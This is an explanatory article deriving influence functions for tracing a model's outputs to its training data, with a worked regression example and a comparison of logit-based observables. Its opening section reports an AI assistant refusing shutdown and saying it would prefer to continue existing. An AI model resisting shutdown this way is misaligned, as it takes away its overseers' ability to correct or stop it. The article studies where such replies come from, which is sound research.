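# Tracing a model's loss or logits back to its training data with the chain rule

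## The question and the formula that answers it

Influence functions are a statistical technique for estimating how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less. Researchers use them for training data attribution, which means working out which training texts or images account for something the model does. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of the technique on language models, lists debugging, data curation, and paying the data's rights holders among the uses.

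*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) includes an example early in the paper in which a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to a shutdown. The assistant refuses, saying in part, "I would prefer to continue existing and learning." Which training documents made that reply more likely? If the model were splicing together passages from its training data, those documents should contain nearly the same thoughts. If they were related to the reply only by theme, that would be a sign that the model has picked up higher-level concepts, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the study, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*.

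The answer depended on the size of the model. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared short strings of words with the reply and little else. One was about bishops in the American colonies after the Revolution, another about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing." For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. These results call for some caution because the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant (a model with further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), while the scores are for a pretrained model without that extra training. Grosse and colleagues could also search only a fraction of the pretraining text, so they probably missed some stronger influences.

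The direct way to measure how a document affected a model would be to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the two versions. But pretraining a large model costs millions of dollars, and every document would need a separate run. Influence functions use a derivative instead of retraining.

The same question comes up for fine-tuning. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies models that become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. Training on examples with high influence scores raised the rate of misaligned answers, and training on those with low scores lowered it. It remained unclear what the high-scoring examples had in common. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those traits worked less well than choosing them by influence.

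### Parameters, loss and observables

A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector $\theta$ with $D$ entries. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

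The loss $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts an example $z$. When $z$ is a sequence of tokens $z_1,\dots,z_T$, Grosse and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\theta),$$

which is zero if the model gives every actual token a probability of one, and grows as those probabilities fall. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over $N$ training examples small. Developers usually keep some text out of training. The loss on this held-out data shows how well the model predicts text it did not learn from.

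The gradient of a quantity, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the vector of its $D$ partial derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of fastest increase and is zero at a minimum. The Hessian is the $D \times D$ matrix of second derivatives. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move and, at a minimum, how steeply the quantity rises in each direction.

An observable, $f(\theta)$, is a single number that depends on the parameters and whose change someone wants to explain. In the shutdown case Grosse and colleagues take

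$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt};\theta),$$

where the prompt is the person's message and the completion is the reply. The loss on held-out text would also serve, as would a single logit, though the choice can affect which training examples come out on top.

### How the parameters respond to one example

Give one training example, $z_m$, an adjustable extra weight $\epsilon$. The trained parameters then depend on $\epsilon$:

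$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) \Big], \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives back ordinary training, and $\theta^\star$ on its own means $\theta^\star(0)$. The parameter response is $d\theta^\star/d\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$, the rate at which the trained parameters start to move as the weight on $z_m$ rises. Suppose that training has reached a minimum of $J$, and that the loss curves upward there in every direction, so that the Hessian $H = \nabla_\theta^2 J(\theta^\star)$ is positive definite and has an inverse. (Large neural networks generally meet neither condition, which is why practitioners use a damped stand-in for $H$.)

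The derivation starts from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. That is true of the reweighted objective as well, for any small $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Since the left-hand side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. The weight $\epsilon$ enters both through the parameters and as the factor in front of the second term, so the product rule and the chain rule give

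$$\Big[\nabla_\theta^2 J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))\Big]\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the second term in the bracket disappears and the first becomes $H$:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star) = 0.$$

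Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ and rearranging yields the parameter response:

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

This argument depends on the minimum moving smoothly with $\epsilon$, without jumping elsewhere. The implicit function theorem, which Grosse and colleagues use, guarantees this for small enough $\epsilon$ when $H$ is invertible. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) reach the same expression by expanding the zero-gradient condition in a Taylor series and dropping the higher-order terms. They say that their derivation is not fully rigorous.

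We can also read the result in terms of forces. Extra weight on $z_m$ pushes the parameters downhill on that example's loss with a force of $-\epsilon\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$. As the parameters move by a small amount $\delta$, the average loss over the whole training set pushes back with a force of $H\delta$. The parameters settle where the two forces balance.

### From the parameters to the observable

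The parameter response is a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters. Nobody can read 52 billion numbers, and hardly any of them would mean much alone. The observable turns them into one. Because $f$ depends on $\epsilon$ only by way of the parameters, the chain rule says to multiply each parameter's rate of change by the sensitivity of $f$ to that parameter, and then to add up the products:

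$$\frac{d f(\theta^\star(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = \sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{d\theta_j^\star}{d\epsilon} = \nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}.$$

Substituting the parameter response gives the influence of $z_m$ on $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

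In words, influence is minus the query gradient (the gradient of the observable), times the inverse Hessian, times the training gradient (the gradient of the example's loss). For a change of weight $\epsilon$, the predicted change in the observable is

$$f(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) - f(\theta^\star) \approx \epsilon\,\mathcal{I}_f(z_m).$$

This estimate is linear, but the minimum moves along a curve, and the observable generally changes nonlinearly along that path. The estimate is therefore most accurate for small changes. Koh and Liang left open how to handle larger changes, such as the effect of a whole subpopulation of hospital patients on a model.

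The query gradient says which movements of the parameters would raise the observable and by how much. A training example may shift the parameters a long way and still have no influence on $f$, if it shifts them in directions to which $f$ is indifferent. The training gradient is the example's own push. It tends to be small for an example that the model already predicts well. The inverse Hessian decides how far a given push gets. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular directions $u_k$ along which it acts as plain multiplication by a number $\lambda_k$, here the curvature of the loss in that direction, and in terms of these the formula becomes

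$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{\big(u_k^\top \nabla_\theta f\big)\big(u_k^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m)\big)}{\lambda_k}.$$

The same push moves the parameters a thousand times less along a stiff direction with curvature 100 than along a loose one with curvature 0.1. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Moving in a stiff direction would raise the loss on many of them, while moving in a loose direction affects few, so a single example can move the parameters further.

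Koh and Liang checked that every one of these pieces matters, using a small classifier that tells handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. The classifier is a logistic regression, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a loss of $\log(1+\exp(-y\,\theta^\top x))$ for an image $x$. The influence of a training image on the loss at a test image then works out as

$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\;x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x,$$

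where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label on the training image. An image that the model gets right with 99% confidence has a factor of 0.01, and one on which it is undecided has 0.5, so the undecided case pushes fifty times harder, other things being equal. When Koh and Liang left this factor out, they overestimated the influence of many training images whose true influence was close to zero.

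Leaving out the inverse Hessian makes the sign of the whole expression depend only on the labels, because pixel values are never negative and so $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$ is never negative either. Every training 7 then appears to help the model recognise a test 7, and every 1 appears to hurt. With the inverse Hessian restored, many of the harmful images were themselves 7s, which simple similarity between images could not show. The model treated these 7s as so unlike the test image that training on them made it less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

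### Sign and scale

Adding a second copy of $z_m$ to the training set corresponds to $\epsilon = +1/N$, and removing the existing copy corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$. (An addition leaves $N+1$ examples, but dividing the total loss by $N$ or by $N+1$ doesn't change where its minimum lies.) The predicted change in the observable is $+\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)/N$ for an addition and $-\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)/N$ for a removal. These predictions are equal and opposite because they use the same linear approximation, but the changes from actual retraining may not be.

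Suppose there are a million training examples, and one of them has an influence of 2,000 on the log-probability of a completion. Adding a copy of that example should raise the log-probability by 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.002, which makes the completion about 0.2% more likely, so a large score can correspond to a very small effect.

Other papers put the factor of $N$ elsewhere. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sums the losses instead of averaging them and gives every example a weight close to one. This makes the Hessian $N$ times larger and the influence $N$ times smaller. Removing an example lowers its weight from one to zero, a change of $-1$ instead of $-1/N$, so the predicted change in the observable is the same. Raw scores from papers with different conventions are comparable only after conversion.

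An influence is positive when putting more weight on the training example increases the observable $f$, so its sign depends on the choice of $f$. If a training document makes a completion more likely, its influence on the completion's log-probability is positive. The loss on the completion is minus that log-probability, so its gradient has the opposite sign and the document's influence on the loss is negative. Koh and Liang work with test loss, and add a minus sign when they want helpful examples to have positive scores.

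Grosse and colleagues use the terms "helpful" and "harmful" for opposite effects. They note that other papers use "proponents" and "opponents", or "excitatory" and "inhibitory" examples. None of these terms implies that the effect is good. In the shutdown case, the passage about Hal is a helpful example because it makes the refusal more likely, whether or not the developers want the model to refuse.

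We can check the minus sign in the formula by taking the loss on $z_m$ itself as the observable. Both gradients are then the same vector $g$, and the influence is $-g^\top H^{-1} g$, which cannot be positive when $H$ is positive definite. More weight on an example therefore lowers the model's loss on it, as expected. Koh and Liang used this quantity, the example's self-influence, to clean data. They flipped the labels on a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss.

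The zero-gradient condition also implies that, at an exact minimum of the average loss, the influences of all $N$ training examples on any observable sum to zero. The training gradients cancel there, and raising every example's weight by the same amount doesn't move the minimum. In the classical setting, influence is therefore relative, and an example can raise the observable only if others lower it.

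### Where the idea comes from

The name comes from robust statistics, the study of how badly a few strange data points can distort an estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies, in the words of its abstract, "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional." An estimator is a rule, such as the mean or the median, that turns data into a number. Viewing it as a functional means treating the whole distribution of the data as its input, so the derivative gives the effect of adding a little probability at one point. As that point moves away from the rest of the data, the effect grows without limit for the mean but typically stays bounded for the median.

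Work on regression was concerned with individual cases. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) point out that a least-squares fit can reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables. They illustrate their methods on data from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. Such problems were small, and Koh and Liang cite one from that paper with 24 data points and 10 parameters. For the parameter response itself, Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's later book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). They also mention earlier related ideas, including Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife (1972).

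Koh and Liang brought the technique to modern machine learning. They applied the chain rule to the loss at a test point and showed how to estimate the result without writing out the Hessian. Loss is still a common observable. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) prefer it to measures such as accuracy because it is available for every language task. Grosse and colleagues stated the formula for any "measurable quantity" $f(\theta)$, with validation loss and logits as examples, and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million. Kreer and colleagues (2026) state the formula just as generally, for what they call an observable, then propose a method that doesn't need the inverse Hessian.

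## A regression example checked against exact refitting

A straight line has only two parameters, so we can refit it by hand and measure the influence formula's error. The model is $y = a + bt$, and the loss on a point $(t, y)$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(a+bt-y)^2$. The four training points are (-1.5, 1), (-0.5, 1), (0.5, 3) and (1.5, 5). We want to predict how removing the second point changes the line, and then how it changes four observables that depend on the line.

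### The change in the line

The $t$-values sum to zero, so the intercept is the mean of the $y$-values, $a = 10/4 = 2.5$, and the slope is $b = \sum ty / \sum t^2 = 7/5 = 1.4$. The residuals, $e = y - (a+bt)$, are 0.6, -0.8, -0.2 and 0.4. For instance, the line has height 1.8 at $t=-0.5$, and the second point lies 0.8 below it.

The training gradient of a point is $-e\,(1, t)$, which for the second point is $0.8 \times (1, -0.5) = (0.8, -0.4)$. The Hessian of the average loss has 1 and $5/4$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The parameter response is therefore

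$$-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\left(\frac{0.8}{1},\ \frac{-0.4}{1.25}\right) = (-0.8,\ 0.32).$$

Removal means $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the predicted change in $(a, b)$ is (0.2, -0.08), and the predicted new line is $2.7 + 1.32t$.

The three remaining points have a mean $t$ of 1/6 and a mean $y$ of 3. Refitting them exactly by least squares gives a slope of $6/4.667 = 1.286$ and an intercept of $3 - 1.286/6 = 2.786$. The true change in (intercept, slope) is (0.286, -0.114). The formula gives exactly the right direction, but the true change is 43% larger in both parameters.

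### Four observables

The chain rule takes the dot product of the predicted parameter change and the query gradient. For the prediction at $t=1$, which is $a+b$, the query gradient is (1, 1), so the predicted change is $0.2 - 0.08 = 0.12$. For the loss on a test point, the query gradient is the model's error (prediction minus target) times $(1, t)$. On the test point (1, 4), the line predicts 3.9, so the query gradient is (-0.1, -0.1). On (-1, 0.7), it predicts 1.1, so the query gradient is (0.4, -0.4). The fourth observable is the mean of these two losses, so its query gradient is the mean of their gradients, (0.15, -0.25).

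| Observable | Value before removal | Change predicted by the formula | Predicted line, true observable | Exact refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at $t=1$ | 3.9 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.171 |
| Loss on (1, 4) | 0.005 | -0.012 | -0.0048 | -0.00245 |
| Loss on (-1, 0.7) | 0.08 | +0.112 | +0.1512 | +0.24 |
| Mean of the two losses | 0.0425 | +0.05 | +0.0732 | +0.119 |

All the signs are correct, but the formula predicts a fall in the first loss about five times as large as the actual fall, and a rise in the second less than half as large as the actual rise. The mean also hides that removing the training point lowers the loss on one test point and raises it on the other. Any average over many queries can hide such differences.

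### Error in the response and error in the observable

The formula gives a new loss on (1, 4) of $0.005 - 0.012 = -0.007$, but half a squared error cannot be negative. This happens because the formula follows the tangent to the loss at a prediction of 3.9, which keeps falling after the prediction passes 4, where the loss itself starts to rise. The exact refit predicts 4.071, so it overshoots the target, which undoes much of the reduction in loss.

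The fourth column of the table separates this problem from the error in the line by putting the predicted parameters into the true observable. The line $2.7 + 1.32t$ gives 4.02 at $t=1$, so the loss there is 0.0002, a change of -0.0048. By this accounting, linearising the observable contributes 0.0072 of the formula's total error of 0.00955 on this loss, and linearising the response contributes the other 0.00235. For the loss on (-1, 0.7), linearising the response contributes more, 0.0888 of a total error of 0.128. The prediction at $t=1$ has no error from linearising the observable, because it is linear in $a$ and $b$.

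Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, suggest the same substitution for curved observables, at some extra computing cost, and advise choosing an observable with low curvature where possible. Their own analysis splits the error in the other order. They first correct the parameters and then add a term for the curvature of the observable,

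$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top\,\nabla_\theta^2 f\;\Delta\theta,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the corrected parameter change. For the loss on (1, 4), putting the exact parameter change into the tangent gives $-0.1 \times 0.171 = -0.0171$. That is further from the truth than the original -0.012! The curvature term, $\tfrac12 \times 0.171^2 = 0.0147$, then brings the answer back to -0.00245. So there is no unique way to share out the blame, and fixing only the response can make a prediction worse when the two errors were partly cancelling.

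The curvature term is never negative for a convex loss (one that curves upward or stays flat in every direction). When removal raises the loss, the tangent misses part of the rise, which adds to any underestimate of the parameter change. When removal lowers the loss, the two errors act in opposite directions. Koh and colleagues saw this pattern in logistic regression when they removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training points. Predictions were generally too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. The predicted rankings were much more accurate than the predicted sizes, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects.

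### Leverage

Why was the parameter change too small by exactly the same factor in both entries? The influence formula uses the Hessian of all four points, but once the second point has gone, the other three resist the move alone. Write $x = (1, t)^\top$ for the removed point and $A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ for the sum over all four points, which is $4H$. The predicted change is $-A^{-1}x\,e$. Refitting replaces $A$ with $A - xx^\top$. Since

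$$(A - xx^\top)\,A^{-1}x = (1-h)\,x, \qquad h = x^\top A^{-1}x,$$

the exact change is

$$\Delta\theta = -(A - xx^\top)^{-1}x\,e = \frac{-A^{-1}x\,e}{1-h}.$$

This is the predicted change divided by $1-h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage. In this dataset $h = 1/4 + t^2/5$, so the second point has leverage 0.3. The formula then gives $(0.2, -0.08)/0.7 = (0.286, -0.114)$, which matches the refit. The same identity gives every leave-one-out line from a single fit, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, provided no $h$ equals 1.

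A point's leverage is how far its fitted value moves when its own $y$-value moves by one unit. It depends on where the point sits along the $t$-axis, not on its $y$-value. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. When it is 1, the line must pass through the point whatever its $y$-value, and without that point the remaining data can't determine all the parameters.

The fourth point, at the end of the line, has $h = 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.7$. The formula predicts that removing it changes the parameters by (-0.1, -0.12), which is 30% of the true change of (-0.333, -0.4) found by refitting.

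Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, show where the missing part goes. They let the weight $w$ on one point vary, with 1 meaning that the point counts in full and 0 that it is gone, and find that the parameters change at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dw} = \frac{A^{-1}x\,e}{\big(1-(1-w)h\big)^2}.$$

The influence formula uses the rate at $w=1$ for the whole path from $w=1$ to $w=0$, but the rate rises as $w$ falls. At $w=0$, it has grown by a factor of $1/0.7^2$, or about two, for the second point and $1/0.3^2$, or about eleven, for the fourth. Averaging the rate over the path recovers the factor $1/(1-h)$.

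The formula overestimates the effect of adding a second copy of a point, because the copy also adds curvature to the loss. The divisor becomes $1+h$. For the second point, the formula predicts a change of (-0.2, 0.08), and the exact change is (-0.154, 0.062). The formula's prediction for removing a point is equal and opposite to its prediction for duplicating it, but it underestimates the effect of removal.

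### When leverage changes the ranking

If every point had the same leverage, the error in the response would be harmless for ranking, at least with a linear observable. But leverages differ. Take the prediction at $t=0$, which is just the intercept, and remove each point in turn:

| Removed point | Residual | Leverage | Predicted change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (-1.5, 1) | 0.6 | 0.7 | -0.15 | -0.5 |
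| (-0.5, 1) | -0.8 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.286 |
| (0.5, 3) | -0.2 | 0.3 | +0.05 | +0.071 |
| (1.5, 5) | 0.4 | 0.7 | -0.1 | -0.333 |

The formula ranks the second point as the most influential. Refitting puts it third in size, behind both of the end points. (The predicted changes sum to zero, as they must at an exact minimum. The exact changes do not.)

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that this kind of failure can happen in linear regression generally. They argue that the influence function formula leaves out leverage, though other researchers had widely treated it as accurate for linear models. A high correlation between predicted and actual effects offers little reassurance here, because the points with extreme leverage are often the ones that someone searching for influential data most wants to find.

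### DFFIT and a point's effect on itself

Statisticians have long had a name for one case of this calculation. DFFIT is the change in a point's own fitted value, with the point included minus without it:

$$\text{DFFIT}_i = \hat y_i - \hat y_{i(-i)} = \frac{h_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The observable is the prediction at $t_i$, and the query gradient is $(1, t_i)$. For the second point, DFFIT is $0.3 \times (-0.8)/0.7 = -0.343$, so including the point lowers the line by 0.343 at its own position. Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, instead differentiates with respect to the point's weight and gets $h_i e_i$, which is -0.24 here. For the fourth point, DFFIT is 0.933 and the derivative is 0.28. Because the observable is linear, the entire gap comes from linearizing the parameters' response to the point's weight.

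DFFIT depends on both leverage and residual, so neither is a reliable guide alone. Welsch used a scaled version, DFFITS, which divides by an estimate of the fitted value's standard error, on house prices in 506 Boston census tracts. The tract with the largest scaled residual, 4.51, had a DFFITS of 0.711, while the tract with the highest leverage, 0.295, had a DFFITS of 1.655. But in Welsch and Kuh's savings data for fifty countries, the United States had high leverage and barely affected the coefficients. Japan had high leverage and a large effect, and its entry later turned out to contain a data error. These checks are now routine, and R Documentation's *influence.measures* describes functions for them in the statistical language R.

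The loss on the removed point itself combines both kinds of error. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, study this loss because attackers can use it to work out whether a model trained on a given example. In linear regression, a point's residual after removal is its old residual divided by $1-h$. With half the squared error as the loss, the exact rise is therefore

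$$\frac{e^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{(1-h)^2}-1\right),$$

while the influence formula gives $e^2h$. For the second point that is 0.333 against a prediction of 0.192. For the fourth it is 0.809 against 0.112, so the formula again puts the two points in the wrong order.

### Beyond four points

The leverages always sum to the number of parameters, so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of points. Here the average is 2/4, which is large. For a line through a million points, it would be two in a million, and the correction for a typical point would be negligible. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) describes the classical result behind this, that leave-one-out estimates converge to influence functions as the dataset grows. The result is less reassuring for models with about as many parameters as training points.

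The exact correction above is one Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the remaining loss. For squared error this approximation is exact, so one step is enough. In logistic regression the Hessian changes as the parameters move, so the step is only approximate, but often still much more accurate than the influence formula. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses logistic regression with $d$ Gaussian features and $n$ examples, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. When one random example is removed, the Newton step's average parameter error scales as $d/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate scales as $d^{3/2}/n^2$, so the advantage of the Newton step grows with the number of features.

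A Newton step normally needs a new inverse Hessian for each removal. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid most of that cost in logistic regression by dividing each example's influence by $1-h_i$, with

$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for the example and $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The experiments removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from five image, text and audio datasets and refitted the model each time. The rescaled predictions were mostly close to the true changes, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. On film reviews, the two methods agreed when examples far outnumbered features, and the ordinary formula became less accurate as the number of examples fell.

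Rescaling corrects each example separately, so it can still miss interactions between examples. Removing the second and fourth points together changes the fitted line to $2.5 + t$ and lowers the prediction at $t=1$ by 0.4. The influence formula predicts a fall of $0.22 - 0.12 = 0.10$. Adding the exact single-point changes gives $0.733 - 0.171 = 0.562$, which is too large because removing either point changes the other's leverage and residual.

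## Scoring one answer: loss, probability, log-odds or logit

Suppose we want to know which training examples make a language model complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The answer is a single token, and the observable could be its loss, probability, log-odds or raw logit. The same options apply to an image classifier, with a class label in place of the token. The choice of observable changes the query gradient but not the parameter response.

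The answer being scored can be incorrect. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) took 1,592 questions that an 8-billion-parameter model got wrong and searched for the training passages behind the wrong answers. They found passages that supported the model's answer in 28.5% of cases. Many of the answers were defensible. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset listed "comedian" as the correct answer.

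### Gradients through the logits

Write $s_1,\dots,s_V$ for the logits of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $y$ for the answer. Softmax gives token $i$ the probability $p_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, and $p$ on its own means $p_y$. Every observable here depends on the parameters only by way of the logits, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta f = \Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_s f.$$

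The first factor is the same for all of them, which leaves only $\nabla_s f$ to compare.

The log-probability is $\log p = s_y - \log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The derivative of the second term with respect to $s_i$ is $p_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s_i} = \mathbf 1[i=y] - p_i,$$

where $\mathbf 1[i=y]$ is 1 for the answer and 0 for any other token. The loss on one token, $-\log p$, also goes by the name of cross-entropy. Its gradient is the same with the sign reversed. The gradient of the probability itself has an extra factor of $p$:

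$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s_i} = p\,\big(\mathbf 1[i=y] - p_i\big).$$

In the log-odds, the softmax denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y} e^{s_j}.$$

Its derivative is 1 with respect to the answer's logit and $-p_i/(1-p)$ with respect to any other. Multiplying these by $1-p$ gives $1-p$ and $-p_i$, which are the entries for $\log p$. With the signs reversed to make both sides losses,

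$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The cross-entropy gradient is therefore $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds. By the same steps, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds.

The raw logit $s_y$ has the simplest gradient, with a 1 for the answer and zeros elsewhere. To see all four side by side, take a vocabulary of three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 for "Paris", 0.06 for "Lyon" and 0.04 for "London":

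| Observable | Paris | Lyon | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.1 | -0.06 | -0.04 |
| Probability | 0.09 | -0.054 | -0.036 |
| Log-odds | 1 | -0.6 | -0.4 |
| Raw logit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are multiples of one another. The fourth is not.

### Confident answers

When the model is nearly certain of its answer, $1-p$ is close to zero, and both the probability and the log-probability hardly respond to changes in the logits. This is called saturation. The table gives the linear estimates for a rise of 0.1 in the log-odds:

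| Starting probability | Change in log-probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.00099 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

The probability barely responds to changes in the log-odds when it is close to 0 or 1, while the log-probability is this insensitive only when the probability is close to 1. For example, raising the probability from 99% to 99.9999% increases the log-odds by 9.22 but the log-probability by only 0.01.

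*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which attributes a model's decisions to the words of its input, gives an example of how saturation can hide a cue's effect. Two cues in the input support the same answer. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large drop, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so someone looking only at the probability could conclude that the cue hardly mattered.

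The gradient of the log-odds doesn't vanish in this way. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that its length, taken with respect to the logits, always lies between $\sqrt{1+1/(V-1)}$ and $\sqrt2$. The length of the cross-entropy gradient is at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$. The lower bound doesn't apply to the gradient with respect to the parameters, which can still be small if the logits barely respond to the parameters.

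Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used log-odds for another reason in *Forbidden Facts*. They told the chat model Llama-2 not to say a certain word, and measured how much each of its internal components helped suppress that word when it was the right answer. If we treat the components as independent pieces of evidence for or against the word, their contributions add up in log-odds, as in Bayes' rule, but not in probabilities.

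But the log-odds are too sensitive for some questions. If we want to know how often a model will give an answer when it samples from its probabilities, the probability is the right measure. A rise from 99.99% to 99.999% barely changes how often the model gives the answer, but it raises the log-odds by 2.3, about as much as a rise from 50% to 91%.

How far a probability can still rise also affects experimental results. Chang and colleagues took one more training step on each passage that their method had retrieved, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average rise was 0.69% for facts the model already knew and 1.42% for facts it got wrong. Passages retrieved by BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, showed the same pattern (0.30% and 0.66%). The larger rise was therefore probably due to lower starting probabilities, which are easier to raise, rather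 than to better passages.

The log-odds is infinite at $p=1$, and a computer will often round a very confident probability to exactly 1. The audit of decision models had only probabilities, so it clipped them to keep them slightly away from 0 and 1. Changing the clipping threshold from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ did not change the ranking of the words. With access to the logits, we can instead compute the log-odds as $s_y - \log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s_j}$, without computing $1-p$.

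### Why three of the observables give the same ranking

If a training example has influence $\mathcal I$ on the log-odds of one answer, its influence is $(1-p)\,\mathcal I$ on the log-probability, $p(1-p)\,\mathcal I$ on the probability, and $-(1-p)\,\mathcal I$ on the loss, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. These factors depend on the query and not on the training example. (In Koh and Liang's formula for handwritten digits, the factor $1-p$ appears as $\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})$.) For a given query, the ranking of training examples is therefore the same whether influence is measured on the log-odds, the log-probability or the probability, and it is reversed for the loss.

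A small query gradient from a confident answer therefore can't make a ranking worse on its own. Chang and colleagues found fewer supporting passages near the top for the most common facts, and suggest saturation as one possible cause. For a one-token answer, that saturation would have to come from the training examples or from how the logits depend on the parameters.

The probability, log-probability and log-odds of one answer always rise and fall together, so retrained models rank in the same order on all three. A test that only checks rankings for one answer can't distinguish the three measures unless it first averages over several training runs.

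The predicted size of a change does depend on which quantity we use. Suppose that $p = 0.99$ and that removing some data lowers the log-odds by 5. The probability falls to 0.40, but the tangent predicts a fall of only 0.05 in the log-probability, which would leave the probability at about 0.94. As with the test losses in the regression example, we can avoid this part of the error by predicting the change in a less curved quantity, here the log-odds, and then converting the result. The prediction for the log-odds may be wrong too.

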